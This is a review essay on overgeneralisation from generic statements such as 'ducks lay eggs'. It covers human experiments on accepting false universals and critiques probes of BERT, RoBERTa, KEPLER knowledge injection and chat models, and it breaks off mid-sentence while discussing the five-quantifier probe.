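# Overgeneralisation in Pre-trained Language Models: Evidence, Probing Methods and Links to Stereotypes

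## Generic statements, quantifiers and the human tendency to overgeneralise

Most English speakers accept the sentence "ducks lay eggs", although drakes and ducklings do not lay them. They reject "ducks are female", even though only female ducks lay eggs, so at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs. "All ducks lay eggs" is false because drakes don't, yet in experiments people judge sentences like this true about half the time.

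That mistake is overgeneralisation, applying a pattern to cases where it does not hold. Language models, which learn to predict text from large amounts of human writing, make similar-looking mistakes. Researchers who study those mistakes have borrowed their test sentences and theories from work on people, so the human case comes first.

A generic statement, or generic, is a generalisation about a kind that contains no quantifier, such as "ducks lay eggs". Quantifiers are words such as "all", "most" and "some" that specify how much of a kind a claim covers. A universal statement, such as "all ducks lay eggs", covers every member of the kind, so a single exception (a member or subtype that lacks the property) makes it false. Generics allow exceptions. For example, people accept "birds can fly" even though penguins cannot.

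People accept some generics that are true of few members of a kind and reject others that are true of most. Prevalence is the share of a kind's members that have a property, or P(property | kind). Cue validity is the reverse probability, P(kind | property), which measures how strongly having the property indicates membership of the kind. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" has a tiny prevalence but a high cue validity, since an insect that carries malaria is a mosquito. "Ducks lay eggs" is low on both measures, since most ducks don't lay eggs and plenty of other animals do, yet people accept it. They mostly reject "Canadians are right-handed", although its prevalence is far above one half. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie (2012) concludes that acceptance depends on frequency and also on whether the property is dangerous or otherwise striking, or belongs to the nature of the kind.

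Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), in *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, distinguish several kinds of generic. A majority characteristic generic, such as "tigers have stripes", concerns a typical property that most members of the kind have, with unusual exceptions such as albinos. A minority characteristic generic concerns an equally typical property that only some members have, usually those of one sex, as in "lions have manes" and "ducks lay eggs". A striking generic, such as "mosquitoes carry malaria", concerns something dangerous or shocking that few members do or carry. Other generics, such as "cars have radios", are true but concern properties that are merely common, since a car without a radio is no less a car.

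Linguists disagree about what makes a generic true. In the most widely used analysis, a generic contains an unspoken quantifier, GEN, that ranges over the normal members of the kind. In Ariel Cohen's probabilistic account, "As are B" is true when P(B | A) > 0.5. Cohen adds a relative reading, which requires only that the property be more common in the kind than in the alternatives. On this reading, "Frenchmen eat horsemeat" can be true even if few French people eat it. Other accounts treat a generic as a default rule, which lets a person infer that a particular bird flies and then withdraw the inference on learning that it is a penguin.

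*Generics and Context* (Wajda and Karczewski, 2025) reviews these proposals and measures how much exceptions matter. In the study, 577 Polish speakers judged generics about animals after a short passage that either mentioned exceptions or did not. Mentioning exceptions made no significant difference to judgements of plural generics such as "lions have manes", and a small difference to judgements of singular ones ("a lion has a mane"). So pointing to exceptions is not enough to show that a generic is wrong, whereas a single exception is enough to refute a universal statement.

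### Different errors, different standards

Overgeneralisation in language models takes several forms, and what counts as an error differs between them. The easiest to identify is a quantifier that is too strong, as when a model infers "all ducks lay eggs" from "ducks lay eggs". Whether the quantifier is too strong depends on how many members of the kind have the property.

A model may also apply a generalisation to an exception, concluding that penguins fly because birds do. Researchers call the underlying inference, in which a subtype or individual gets a property because its kind has it, property inheritance. The inference is usually sound. If all one knows about an animal is that it is a bird, it probably flies. The inference goes wrong when more specific knowledge should override it, so a fair test must first establish that the model has that knowledge.

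Overgeneralisation in grammar can be judged only by what speakers of the language accept, whereas a generalisation about birds can be checked against facts about birds. English speakers say both "give a book to the library" and "give the library a book", but with "donate" most of them accept only "donate a book to the library". A learner who says "donate the library a book" has therefore extended a pattern to a verb that does not take it.

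Summaries of science need yet another standard, which is whether the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a trial finds that a drug helped its 200 patients, and a summary reports that the drug helps patients. The summary overgeneralises if the trial's sample and design do not support this broader claim, even though the claim may well turn out to be true.

Assigning a trait to a whole social group mixes these problems together. The trait may be rare in the group, or common in the group and absent in the person under discussion, or the supposed difference from other groups may be exaggerated or made up. Telling these apart takes data about the group, and a claim that survives one check can fail another. (Psychologists have long suspected that generics help to spread stereotypes, which is one reason the topic attracts attention outside linguistics.)

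A model's score on one of these tasks is therefore poor evidence about the others. A system that never writes "all ducks lay eggs" might still overstate how widely the results of a drug trial apply, because avoiding the two mistakes requires different knowledge.

### The experiments on people

In their first experiment, Leslie and colleagues recruited 56 native English speakers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant answered yes or no to 72 test sentences, mixed with 60 factual ones on topics such as the capital of France. The test sentences covered six types of property. Each property appeared with "some", with "all", or as a generic, and no participant saw the same property in two forms.

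| Type of statement | Example | "Yes" to the generic | "Yes" with "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True by definition, or nearly | Triangles have three sides | 90% | mostly accepted |
| Majority characteristic | Tigers have stripes | 96% | 78% |
| Minority characteristic | Lions have manes | 85% | 51% |
| Common but not characteristic | Cars have radios | 82% | 13% |
| Striking | Mosquitoes carry malaria | 77% | 14% |
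| False as a generic | Canadians are right-handed | 38% | mostly rejected |

The 51 percent is the famous number. Leslie and colleagues named the tendency behind it the generic overgeneralisation effect: people accept a false universal statement because they accept the matching generic. (The figure pools all the minority characteristic items, from kangaroo pouches to deer antlers, so it is not a figure for ducks alone.)

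People accepted "cars have radios" almost as often as "lions have manes", but when "all" was added, acceptance collapsed for the sentences about cars while more than half of it remained for those about lions. The error therefore requires a property that is characteristic of the kind, not just a true generic. Leslie and colleagues suggest that this is because characteristic properties usually belong to every normal member, so treating the generic as a universal seldom leads to mistakes. The 78 percent for tigers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment did not check whether participants knew that stripeless tigers exist.

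People might also accept "all ducks lay eggs" because they wrongly believe that male ducks lay eggs. To test this, the team had another 40 participants judge sentences such as "male ducks lay eggs" and "female lions have manes". Half the participants did so before the main task and half after it. Participants rejected these false sentences 84 percent of the time, excluding those about cardinals. The team dropped cardinals from all its analyses because 73 percent of participants believed that female cardinals are red. Participants who took the knowledge test after the main task accepted the minority characteristic universals on 50 percent of trials, compared with 32 percent for those who took it first.

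Some of those acceptances came from people who had the biology wrong. Excluding them leaves cases where the same person denies that male ducks lay eggs but agrees that all ducks do. This happened on 40 percent of trials when the knowledge test came last and on 19 percent when it came first. Among trials on which people had the fact right, the rates were about 48 percent and 23 percent, so having the exceptions fresh in mind roughly halved the error but did not eliminate it.

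A rate near 50 percent could also mean that people were guessing. In the last experiment, 40 participants therefore saw a false universal, such as "all ducks lay eggs", beside a true alternative, such as "some ducks do not lay eggs", and marked on a six-point scale which they agreed with more. For minority characteristic properties the average was 3.56, almost at the midpoint. But the answers clustered towards the ends of the scale, so the people who preferred the false universal did so with some confidence.

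The effect also appears in Polish and with other sentences. Wajda and Karczewski (2020), in *Do All Eagles Fly High?*, asked 313 Polish speakers to judge universal statements such as "all snakes lay eggs" and found the same tendency to accept false ones.

### Why people accept false universals

Nobody in this literature doubts that people say yes to "all ducks lay eggs". The argument is over what they mean by it.

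Leslie's answer is the generics-as-default hypothesis, which holds that the mind has an automatic, early-developing way of generalising from individuals to kinds, and that generics express those generalisations. Understanding "all" then takes effort because a person has to override the default, and people sometimes fail and judge the generic instead. The hypothesis would explain why no known language has a special word that marks a sentence as generic, since generics would be what speakers get when they add nothing. It is also consistent with a study by Hollander, Gelman and Star (2002), in which three-year-olds gave the same pattern of answers to questions about "all", "some" and the bare kind. Older children and adults gave that pattern for generics. The same three-year-olds handled "all" well when the question was about crayons in a box.

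Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Stockall and Katsos (2017), in *A New Look at the 'Generic Overgeneralisation' Effect*, think that most of these answers are not errors. Their main alternative is quantifier domain restriction, in which people narrow a quantifier to the relevant cases, as they ordinarily do in conversation. If someone says there was rhubarb pie for dessert and everyone developed a rash, "everyone" means the dinner guests. Likewise, "all ducks" in "all ducks lay eggs" might mean all the ducks that could be expected to lay, which makes the sentence true. People might also take "all ducks" to mean all kinds of duck (mallards, eiders and so on), and the sentence is true on that reading too. This second reading would explain part of the table above, since there are no species of clock for "all clocks are round" to range over.

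People also use the word "all" loosely. Someone who says they left "all" their clothes behind presumably doesn't mean the ones they are wearing. Loose use could explain the tiger example, where "almost all" is accurate, but it does little to explain the duck example, because at least half of ducks lay no eggs. For the duck example, Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues point out that "all" can also apply to a group collectively, and ducks as a group do lay eggs.

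Leslie and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They told 27 participants how many ducks there are in the world (431 million, an invented figure) before asking about all ducks, to make a narrow reading difficult. Acceptance of the minority characteristic universals dropped from the original 51 percent to 30 percent, and the team conceded that narrow readings may have contributed to the higher figure. They also asked 16 people to paraphrase the sentences they had judged. About 1 percent of the paraphrases mentioned subtypes and 1.6 percent mentioned a restricted subset, while 36 percent of the paraphrases of universals were generics. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues reply that a population figure may make people think of a biology lesson, where the egg-laying ducks are the relevant ones, and that people cannot always report how they understood a sentence.

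They also question why the task would require much effort. If people fall back on generics when a task is demanding, it is odd that they should do so 78 percent of the time, for tigers and the like, while reading short sentences at home with no time limit. Meyer, Gelman and Stilwell (2011) varied the time pressure. On sentences such as "all dogs have four legs", people were wrong on 20 percent of trials when they could take their time and on 45 percent when told to hurry. Leslie's hypothesis predicts this difference, but the 78 percent remains unexplained because Leslie's participants were more like the unhurried group.

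Varying the context gives a sharper test. Suppose a passage describes three tigers at a zoo, all of them white, and is followed by "each tiger has stripes" or "all tigers have stripes". If people interpret the quantified sentence as a generic, the passage should make little difference to their judgements, and the choice of quantifier should make none. If they restrict the domain, their judgements should depend on the passage, especially for "each", which more or less forces the reader back to the tigers just mentioned. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Stockall and Katsos (2019), in *Contextualising generic and universal generalisations*, ran experiments of this kind in English and Greek. According to Wajda and Karczewski's summary, context changed judgements of universals a great deal and judgements of generics only a little. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues concluded that domain restriction is a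 viable explanation for a significant proportion of the supposed errors. That seems right, although their participants were given a passage that could restrict the domain, and Leslie's were not.

Research in Polish has continued the debate. Karczewski, Wajda and Poniat (2020), in *Do all storks fly to Africa?*, likewise placed the sentences after short passages, some neutral and some stating exceptions. Karczewski (2026), in *Generic overgeneralization effect or quantifier domain restriction?*, counts their study among those that replicated the effect, and notes that the two sides interpret the same pattern of results in opposite ways.

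To decide between the competing explanations, Karczewski had 65 students rewrite sentences without changing the meaning. For false universals such as "all kangaroos have pouches", 56 percent of the rewritten sentences kept a universal quantifier, 36 percent dropped the quantifier and became generics, and only 8 percent mentioned a subset such as female kangaroos. For sentences like "everyone brought presents for Hania", where the speaker obviously means a particular set of people, 33 percent specified that set. Karczewski takes this as support for Leslie's account.

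The present-tense control sentences make that hard to accept. "All the waiters are holding trays" cannot be about every waiter on earth, but only 2 of 90 paraphrases of such sentences named a narrower set. So people can restrict a quantifier without showing it in a paraphrase. They also dropped the quantifier as often from these sentences as from the ones about kangaroos (36 percent in both cases), which suggests that dropping it is a common way to reword a sentence rather than a special sign of thinking in generics.

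On present evidence, the effect probably has more than one cause. Some people restrict "all ducks" to the ducks that matter, some use "all" loosely, and some seem to answer the easier question about ducks in general. This complicates any comparison with language models, because the human error rate on these sentences is well above zero and the models learn from text written by people who use "all" in each of these ways.

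### Why the kind of model matters

Karczewski also treats the behaviour of language models as evidence for Leslie's view. The argument is that models reproduce the patterns in human text, so if they confuse generics with universals, the confusion must be part of how people use language. How much a given result supports that argument depends on how the model was trained.

Developers first train a language model only to predict text, which yields a pre-trained model. One of the two main sorts is the masked language model, such as Google's BERT from 2018, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. A researcher can hide the first word of "all ducks lay eggs" and check the probability the model gives to "all" in the gap. The earliest tests of overgeneralisation, on BERT and a successor called RoBERTa, used gaps of this kind. The other sort, which includes the GPT family,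 predicts each word from the words before it, so it can continue a passage or score a whole sentence. Researchers often convert these probabilities into surprisal, −log p, which is high for unlikely words. With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits and one with probability 1/1024 has 10. A probe is any test built so that a model's response or internal state shows how it treats a pattern.

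Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are instruction-tuned, which means that their developers trained a pre-trained model further to answer requests, using example answers and ratings of its replies. If such a model is asked whether all ducks lay eggs and answers that only the females do, the answer may come from pre-training, from raters rewarding careful replies, or from the model working through the question in writing before it answered. Tuning can hide a tendency learned in pre-training, and it can also create a new one, for instance if raters prefer confident, sweeping answers. The reply is therefore weak evidence about what the model learned in pre-training.

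Pre-trained models have the opposite drawback. A model that gives "all" a high probability before "ducks lay eggs" is predicting which words people write, and may not be treating the claim as true. The best way to separate the effects of pre-training and tuning is to test the same model before and after tuning. This is possible only if the developer has released both versions, and the companies behind the leading chat models generally don't release the pre-trained one.

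## Fill-in-the-blank tests with masked language models

Ralethe and Buys (2022), in *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models*, were the first to look for the generic overgeneralisation effect in language models. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, masked language models from 2018 and 2019 that were not tuned to follow instructions. Their main test puts a blank before a generic, as in "[blank] lions have manes", and checks which words the model ranks highest to fill it. They concluded that both models overgeneralise, and that giving the models facts about animals reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. These conclusions are much stronger than the data support, partly because of how they scored the answers and where the sentences came from.

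### The test sentences

The sentences came from GenericsKB, a database of about 3.4 million general statements. Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark (2020) filtered it from 1.7 billion sentences, nearly all from a 2001 crawl of .edu websites. Their 27 hand-written rules kept sentences that looked like generics, such as those opening with a bare plural ("dogs are..."), and dropped those opening with "a" or "the". A sentence that opened with "all" or "some" could stay if the rest passed. Crowdworkers then judged whether 10,000 of the remaining sentences each expressed a useful, general truth, and the team trained a BERT classifier on those judgements to give every sentence a confidence score.

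Ralethe and Buys took sentences that scored above 0.5 and were about 448 kinds of animal. To find minority characteristic generics, they searched for sentences containing "female", "male", "infant", "young", "adult", "mature", "old", "some" or "few", and deleted that word, so "male lions have manes" became "lions have manes". This gave them 5,884 sentences. To find majority characteristic generics, they did the same with "all", "many", "every" and "most", so "all zebras have different stripes" became "zebras have different stripes". This gave them 8,750 sentences. They kept another 60,368 generics about the same animals for training.

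The method takes few resources, but the deleted word is a poor guide to how common a property is. For example, the procedure would turn "Female giraffes have long tongues" into a minority generic, although male giraffes have long tongues too.

The majority set has a worse problem, because overgeneralisation requires exceptions and Ralethe and Buys did not check which of its sentences have any. The GenericsKB crowdworkers were told to reject sentences that are false as written, and one of the examples they saw was "all maps are hand-drawn". A high-scoring sentence that began with "all" was therefore probably true, and a model that fills its gap with "all" restores the original wording.

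### Two scores and six words

For each sentence, the model ranks its whole vocabulary by how well each word fits the gap. Ralethe and Buys looked for six words in that ranking: "all", "every", "most", "some", "few" and "many". They summarised the results with two standard scores.

Mean reciprocal rank takes the position of the first target word in each sentence's ranking, inverts it, and averages over the N sentences:

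MRR = (1/N) × Σ 1/rankᵢ

A target word scores 1 if it ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and 1/10 if it ranks tenth. Precision at 5 is the share of the top five words that are targets. Ralethe and Buys interpret a higher score on either measure as more overgeneralisation.

On minority generics, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.326 for BERT and 0.329 for RoBERTa, about what a model would score if the first quantifier in its ranked predictions were always in third place. On majority generics, BERT scored 0.337 and RoBERTa 0.428. Ralethe and Buys concluded that majority generics are more prone to the effect, though the difference for BERT is tiny. The difference for RoBERTa may also reflect the sampling, since every majority sentence originally contained a quantifier, while many minority sentences contained a word like "male" or "young" instead.

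The study's example shows how much precision depends on the choice of target words. The table lists the models' top five words for "[blank] lions have manes" before and after they received the animal facts. It also gives precision at 5 under the original rule and under a rule that counts only "all" and "every".

| Model | Top five words | Six quantifiers | "All" and "every" only |
|---|---|---|---|
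| BERT, before | All, Most, Some, Every, Many | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| RoBERTa, before | Some, Most, All, Many, Even | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| BERT, after | Mountain, Young, Male, Most, Some | 2/5 | 0/5 |
| RoBERTa, after | Male, Mountain, Sea, Some, Most | 2/5 | 0/5 |

With six target words, RoBERTa looks almost as bad as BERT before the facts went in, and the two tie on reciprocal rank, at 1 each. With only the universal quantifiers as targets, BERT's reciprocal rank stays at 1 and RoBERTa's drops to 1/3. (The example is also far from typical. Average precision at 5 on the minority sentences was about 0.31 for both models.)

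RoBERTa's first choice, "some lions have manes", is true, so it is not evidence of overgeneralisation. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, noting that judging that some ducks lay eggs involves no overgeneralisation. In their own later probes, they count only the step from a generic to a universal as overgeneralisation. Collacciani and Rambelli (2023) had already raised the same objection to "some" in *Interpretation of Generalization in Masked Language Models*.

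The objection seems decisive against the published scores. A model that ranked "some" first for every minority generic would be right every time but would get the worst possible reciprocal rank. "Few lions have manes" would also count as overgeneralisation, although if it is wrong at all, it understates how many lions have manes.

*Cross-Lingual Knowledge Augmentation for Mitigating Generic Overgeneralization in Multilingual Language Models* (Ralethe and Buys, 2025) reuses the same sentences but narrows the targets to "all", "every" and "each". Its starting scores for BERT and RoBERTa match the four from 2022 to three decimal places. This is hard to believe, because the narrower rule should have lowered them, as it does for RoBERTa in the lion example. Ralethe and Buys also describe the models as the large versions, whereas the 2022 study used the smaller base versions. There is therefore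 still no reliable score for how often BERT and RoBERTa favour a universal quantifier in these sentences.

### A natural word for the gap

Even counting only "all" and "every" would leave another problem. English allows only a few kinds of word before "lions have manes", mainly determiners, adjectives and quantifiers. A model that has learned only that "lions" is a plural noun would therefore still rank quantifiers high.

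An earlier experiment supports this. In *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021) tested BERT on sentences such as "[blank] bananas are healthy", for which three native speakers had chosen the best quantifier. In 788 sentences the property was true of all or most members of the kind, and in 808 it was true of fewer. A model that used prevalence should rank "all" higher in the first group. BERT-base gave "all" a mean reciprocal rank of 0.203 in the first group and 0.207 in the second.

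The smaller BERT usually ranked "the" first, in 86 percent of the first group, and often gave the quantifiers probabilities close to zero. Their order (all, some, most) matched how common the words are in a large collection of text. The larger BERT ranked "most" highest of the three, but it also gave "all" nearly the same score in both groups. Apidianaki and Garí Soler conclude that the rankings largely follow word frequency.

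"The" is missing from the top five predictions for lions in Ralethe and Buys's results, possibly because of their training procedure. Before the test, they trained both models further on the 60,368 spare generics, and GenericsKB excludes sentences that open with "the". That extra training could have pushed "the" down the ranking and quantifiers up. Without scores for the original models, it is unclear how much of the reported effect was already present in BERT and RoBERTa as released.

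More generally, the word a model puts in a gap is weak evidence of a belief. Kassner and Schütze (2019) found that masked language models of that period did not distinguish "birds can [blank]" from "birds cannot [blank]". Completing both sentences with "fly" shows that a model associates the word with "birds", but little about which statements it would label true. Participants in Leslie and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, answered yes or no to complete sentences.

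### Injecting facts with KEPLER

Ralethe and Buys hoped that facts about exceptions would correct the models. They took 402,833 facts about the animals they studied from ASCENT KB, a collection of commonsense assertions, and added descriptions of each animal from the website A-Z-Animals. They then trained the models on this material using the KEPLER method (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2019).

KEPLER works on triples, which are facts split into a subject, a relation and an object, such as (elephant, uses, its trunk). In its basic form, the language model reads a description of the subject and turns it into a list of numbers, the vector h. It does the same for the object, giving t. The relation has a vector of its own, r, which training also adjusts. If the triple is true, h + r should land close to t, so the method measures the distance between them:

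d(h, t) = ‖h + r − t‖₁

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. Training then reduces the following loss, or penalty:

L_KE = −log σ(γ − d(h, t)) − (1/n) Σ log σ(d(h′ᵢ, t′ᵢ) − γ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and γ is a fixed threshold. The first term penalises true triples whose distance is above the threshold. The second penalises false triples whose distance is below the threshold. The n false triples are made by replacing the subject or object with a random one. With γ = 4 and natural logarithms, the penalty for a true triple is about 0.05 at distance 1 and about 3.05 at distance 7.

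KEPLER adds this penalty to the usual one for predicting hidden words, so the total is L = L_KE + L_MLM, and trains one network on both tasks. Wang and colleagues kept the hidden-word task because a version trained only on the triples did badly on language tasks.

After the injection, all of Ralethe and Buys's scores dropped sharply.

| Score | Model | Minority, before | Minority, after | Majority, before | Majority, after |
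|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank | BERT | 0.326 | 0.137 | 0.337 | 0.138 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | RoBERTa | 0.329 | 0.135 | 0.428 | 0.152 |
| Precision at 5 | BERT | 0.305 | 0.106 | 0.318 | 0.109 |
| Precision at 5 | RoBERTa | 0.307 | 0.108 | 0.411 | 0.117 |

These are reductions of 58 to 64 percent in mean reciprocal rank. For the same experiment, the 2025 study reports post-injection scores of 0.202 to 0.257 and reductions of 30 to 40 percent, and does not explain the change. It reports larger reductions, of up to 67 percent, from combining two other fact collections, ConceptNet and DBpedia, and similar patterns for mT5, a multilingual model, in English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and SeSotho. Because the baselines are unclear, the exact percentages for BERT and RoBERTa deserve little weight.

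### Correction or displacement

A lower score means that quantifiers moved down the ranking, but it does not show why. Text about lions often contains phrases like "male lions" and "mountain lions", so a model that has just trained on such text will probably rank "male" and "mountain" higher in front of "lions". Every word that moves above the quantifiers lowers the score, even if "all" remains as likely as before relative to "some".

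The lion example fits this account quite well. BERT's first choice after the injection was "mountain", which yields "mountain lions have manes". Mountain lions are pumas, which have no manes, so BERT's top answer was still false even though its score had improved.

Another of the study's examples is harder to explain as corrected knowledge. For "[blank] lions are animals", the right quantifier is "all", so there is no overgeneralisation to correct. After the injection, BERT ranked "mountain", "female" and "white" above "all", and RoBERTa ranked "male", "female", "mountain" and "young" above it. The study gives no ranking from before the injection for this sentence, but displacement would produce this pattern.

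The relative order of the quantifiers is more informative than their absolute rank. RoBERTa ranked "some" ahead of "most" both before and after the injection, so new adjectives entering above them could account for the change. BERT ranked "all" ahead of "most" and "some" before the injection and behind both afterwards, which new adjectives cannot explain. This might be a real correction, but it comes from one sentence. Comparing the probabilities of "all" and "some" across the whole dataset would have settled the matter, but Ralethe and Buys don't report that comparison.

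The study also lacks a control in which the models train on animal text without the facts, or on facts that are wrong. Other work suggests that this matters. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* tested several injection methods, including one named KnowBert, and compared correctly matched facts with random ones. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) reports that across 12 datasets the correct facts gave no advantage. Wang and colleagues did include a control for KEPLER, a RoBERTa trained further on the same general text without the triples. KEPLER beat it on most tests of factual recall, but on commonsense facts from ConceptNet it got 18.7 percent right against the control's 19.0. (Their triples came from Wikidata, which has far more to say about people and films than about manes.)

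Even if the model did learn the facts, it would still have to draw the right conclusion from them. "Male lions have manes" is compatible with "all lions have manes", although Ralethe and Buys expected the first to count against the second. There is a contradiction only if we add that female lions, or young ones, have no manes. ASCENT KB does contain some assertions of that kind, such as that young lions do not have manes.

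BERT might not make the connection even then. In *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, Porada, Sordoni and Cheung inserted facts into BERT's training data and found that it did not get better at the inferences those facts support over the course of pre-training.

### Follow-up probes of the injected models

Ralethe and Buys suspected that the models had not fully understood the facts, and ran two more probes. One used classifiers made by fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa to label sentences as generic or non-generic. These were 90 to 95 percent accurate on the minority and majority sentences. Ralethe and Buys then added quantifiers meant to make the sentences false, as in "most lions have manes" and "few tigers have stripes", and checked how often the classifiers changed their label to non-generic. The classifiers did so for 6 to 10 percent of the sentences before the injection and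 12 to 19 percent after it.

Ralethe and Buys took the low figures as a sign of overgeneralisation, but the classifiers' training made such figures almost inevitable. The classifiers had learned to separate generics from sentences about one individual, such as "a pitbull mauled a child". "Most lions have manes" is false, but it is about a kind, and nothing in the training taught the classifiers to label false statements about kinds as non-generic. Their rejection rates before the injection were close to their ordinary error rates on the sentences without quantifiers (5 to 10 percent), so adding the quantifier seems to have made almost no difference.

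The labels were also noisier than the pitbull example suggests. The non-generic training sentences were those with a GenericsKB confidence score below 0.3, but that score estimates whether a sentence is a useful general truth, so a vague or trivial generalisation about a kind can also score low. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues deliberately included sentences like "most tigers are striped" in their database of generics, so a classifier that accepts "most lions have manes" as generic is consistent with that database.

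The choice of quantifiers adds to the confusion. The team used "few" and "some" for the majority generics, but "some tigers have stripes" is true, and the probe included no universal quantifiers. This probe could not show whether the models distinguish "all lions" from "some lions". A classifier trained on true and false quantified sentences about some animals, and tested on others, could have shown this.

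In the remaining probe, the gap was at the end of the sentence. For "most lions have [blank]", BERT ranked "manes" second and RoBERTa ranked it third, after words such as "eyes" and "heads". Ralethe and Buys count this as a failure because most lions have no mane. The result may reflect only a word association between "lions" and "manes", like the one between "birds" and "fly".

The averages over the whole dataset are more encouraging. For minority generics, the injected BERT gave the original final word a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 after "some" and 0.45 after "most". For majority generics, the figures were 0.65 after "some" and 0.74 after "most". The quantifier therefore affected the predictions in the right direction. However, Ralethe and Buys give no figures from before the injection, and in their 2025 experiments mT5 showed a similar pattern with no added facts, so the injection may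 not have caused the effect.

### Looking at each quantifier separately

Collacciani and Rambelli avoided the scoring problem by comparing the probabilities of "few", "some", "many", "most" and "all" one by one. They tested both sizes of BERT and RoBERTa, as released, on 207 generics about animals, plants and objects.

When the gap came before the generic, BERT gave "some" the highest average probability of any quantifier, and gave "all" a lower one than "many" or "most". In RoBERTa, "all" and "some" were about equally likely. The lion example suggested the opposite contrast between the models, with BERT ranking "all" first and RoBERTa ranking "some" first. The pattern in BERT also held across types of generic, whether the property was part of a definition ("triangles have three sides") or merely typical.

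Frequency only partly explains this. "Few" is more common than "most" in the large web corpus that Collacciani and Rambelli checked, yet all the models ranked "few" as the least likely of the five quantifiers. Most of the sentences describe widespread properties, which "few" doesn't suit, so the models' predictions depended partly on the sentences themselves.

Another experiment compared the models' internal representations of a noun, such as "strawberries", in a generic sentence and in quantified versions of it. The representation in the generic sentence was closest to the one in the "some" version for BERT and the "all" version for RoBERTa. But the similarities differed little between quantifiers, so it is hard to say what the quantifier contributed.

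Their last experiment produced the clearest sign of a universal reading. They put the generic first in the prompt, as in "strawberries have a sweet flavor means that [blank] strawberries have a sweet flavor". "All" became the most likely quantifier in every model. The same happened with 24 sentences about invented kinds, for which the models could not draw on any facts.

The design follows an experiment on people by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), whose participants read a generic about an invented animal and estimated how many of the animals had the property. On average, they estimated close to 100 percent, although people also accepted such generics when told that fewer than 70 percent of the animals had the property. Collacciani and Rambelli conclude that the models associate the generic form with "all" and do so for both real and invented kinds, whereas people can adjust for what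 they know about real animals.

That is better evidence of overgeneralisation than anything in the 2022 study, though the wording of the test may have contributed to the result. "Means that" introduces a restatement or definition, and "all" is common in definitions. Comparing the results with those for a premise that begins with "some" would show whether the models were responding to the generic or to the surrounding wording.

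GPT-style models predict each word only from the words before it, so they cannot use "lions have manes" to fill the gap in "[blank] lions have manes". Researchers have to compare whole sentences instead. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) used a measure of this kind and found that Mistral models favoured "all" for about 40 percent of generics, "most" for another 40 percent and "some" for about 18 percent. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) found that newer models represent generics separately from both "all" and "some", a distinction that was barely visible in BERT and RoBERTa.

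## Asking chat models about quantifiers and exceptions

Researchers can ask a chat model whether all ducks lay eggs and check separately that it knows drakes don't, whereas BERT can only fill in missing words. Allaway and colleagues asked four models released in 2022 and 2023 questions of this kind. They counted only "all" and "every" as overgeneralisation, which avoids the main flaw in Ralethe and Buys's scores. Every model overgeneralised to some extent, at rates from under 10 percent of generics to over 90 percent, depending on the model and the question. The highest rates came from a question worded in a way that makes "all" hard to avoid.

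The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Allaway and colleagues describe GPT-3 as trained without human feedback, but OpenAI had already tuned the version they used, text-davinci-003, to follow instructions. All four models were therefore instruction-tuned, so the results can't show what pre-training alone produces.

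### Generating the exceptions

A model that agrees that all birds can fly may never have learned about penguins. Its mistake would then come from a missing fact and wouldn't show that it confuses generics with universals. Leslie and colleagues addressed this problem by asking their participants about male ducks. To do the same for thousands of generics, Allaway and colleagues needed thousands of exceptions, so they built a system that generates them with a language model.

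For each generic, the system gave an older version of GPT-3 an unfinished text, such as "Generally, birds can fly. However, some birds cannot fly. These include:". GPT-3 continued with subtypes such as penguins and ostriches. A second template asked for circumstances in which birds cannot fly, which produced exceptions such as birds with a broken wing. Other templates produced instances that fit the generic, such as owls. The system then discarded any resulting statement that GPT-3.5-Turbo classified as false, leaving 230,817 exceptions and 139,018 instances for 16,655 generics.

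Only about a fifth of those exceptions could contradict a universal statement. The system allows for emphasis, so "BIRDS can fly", with stress on the first word, can mean that birds are the animals that fly. Bats are an exception to that claim, but they don't make "all birds can fly" false. The probes used only the 44,724 ordinary exceptions, in which a member of the kind lacks the property, and only those about animals.

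Human judges accepted 94 percent of the ordinary exceptions to a sample of everyday generics. The animal generics came from Ralethe and Buys's collection, which contains oddities such as "young gazelle break vertebrae". Annotators barely agreed on which exceptions to these were valid, with an agreement score of 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Among the ten highest-ranked exceptions for each animal generic, about 63 percent concerned special circumstances such as injury or captivity. Someone who says that all sparrows can fly is normally leaving injured sparrows aside. If the same person agrees that a sparrow with a broken wing can't fly, the two answers conflict in strict logic, but this is ordinary domain restriction. It is a much milder lapse than saying that all ducks lay eggs, because drakes are not a special circumstance of this kind.

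### The five best quantifiers

The main probe used 10,488 generics. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "[blank] birds can fly", followed by "What are the 5 best quantifiers to fill in the blank?". If "all" or "every" appeared anywhere in the answer, the generic counted as a case of overgeneralisation.

Allaway and colleagues asked models for a ranked list of five answers to approximate the variety of replies from many human participants, because a model gives much the same reply each time. The list is a poor substitute because a participant who accepts "all ducks lay eggs" has endorsed a false statement, whereas listing "all" fifth, after "most", "many", "some" and "few", does not endorse it. A careful person asked for five quantifiers might write the same list.

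The number five makes this worse. As examples of answers that would not count as overgeneralisation, Allaway and colleagues give "many", "most", "some" and "few", which is only four. A model that knew just those and the two universals would have to include "all" or "every" to reach five. More generally, if a model picked five different quantifiers at random from n common ones, two of them universal, the chance of including at least one universal would be:

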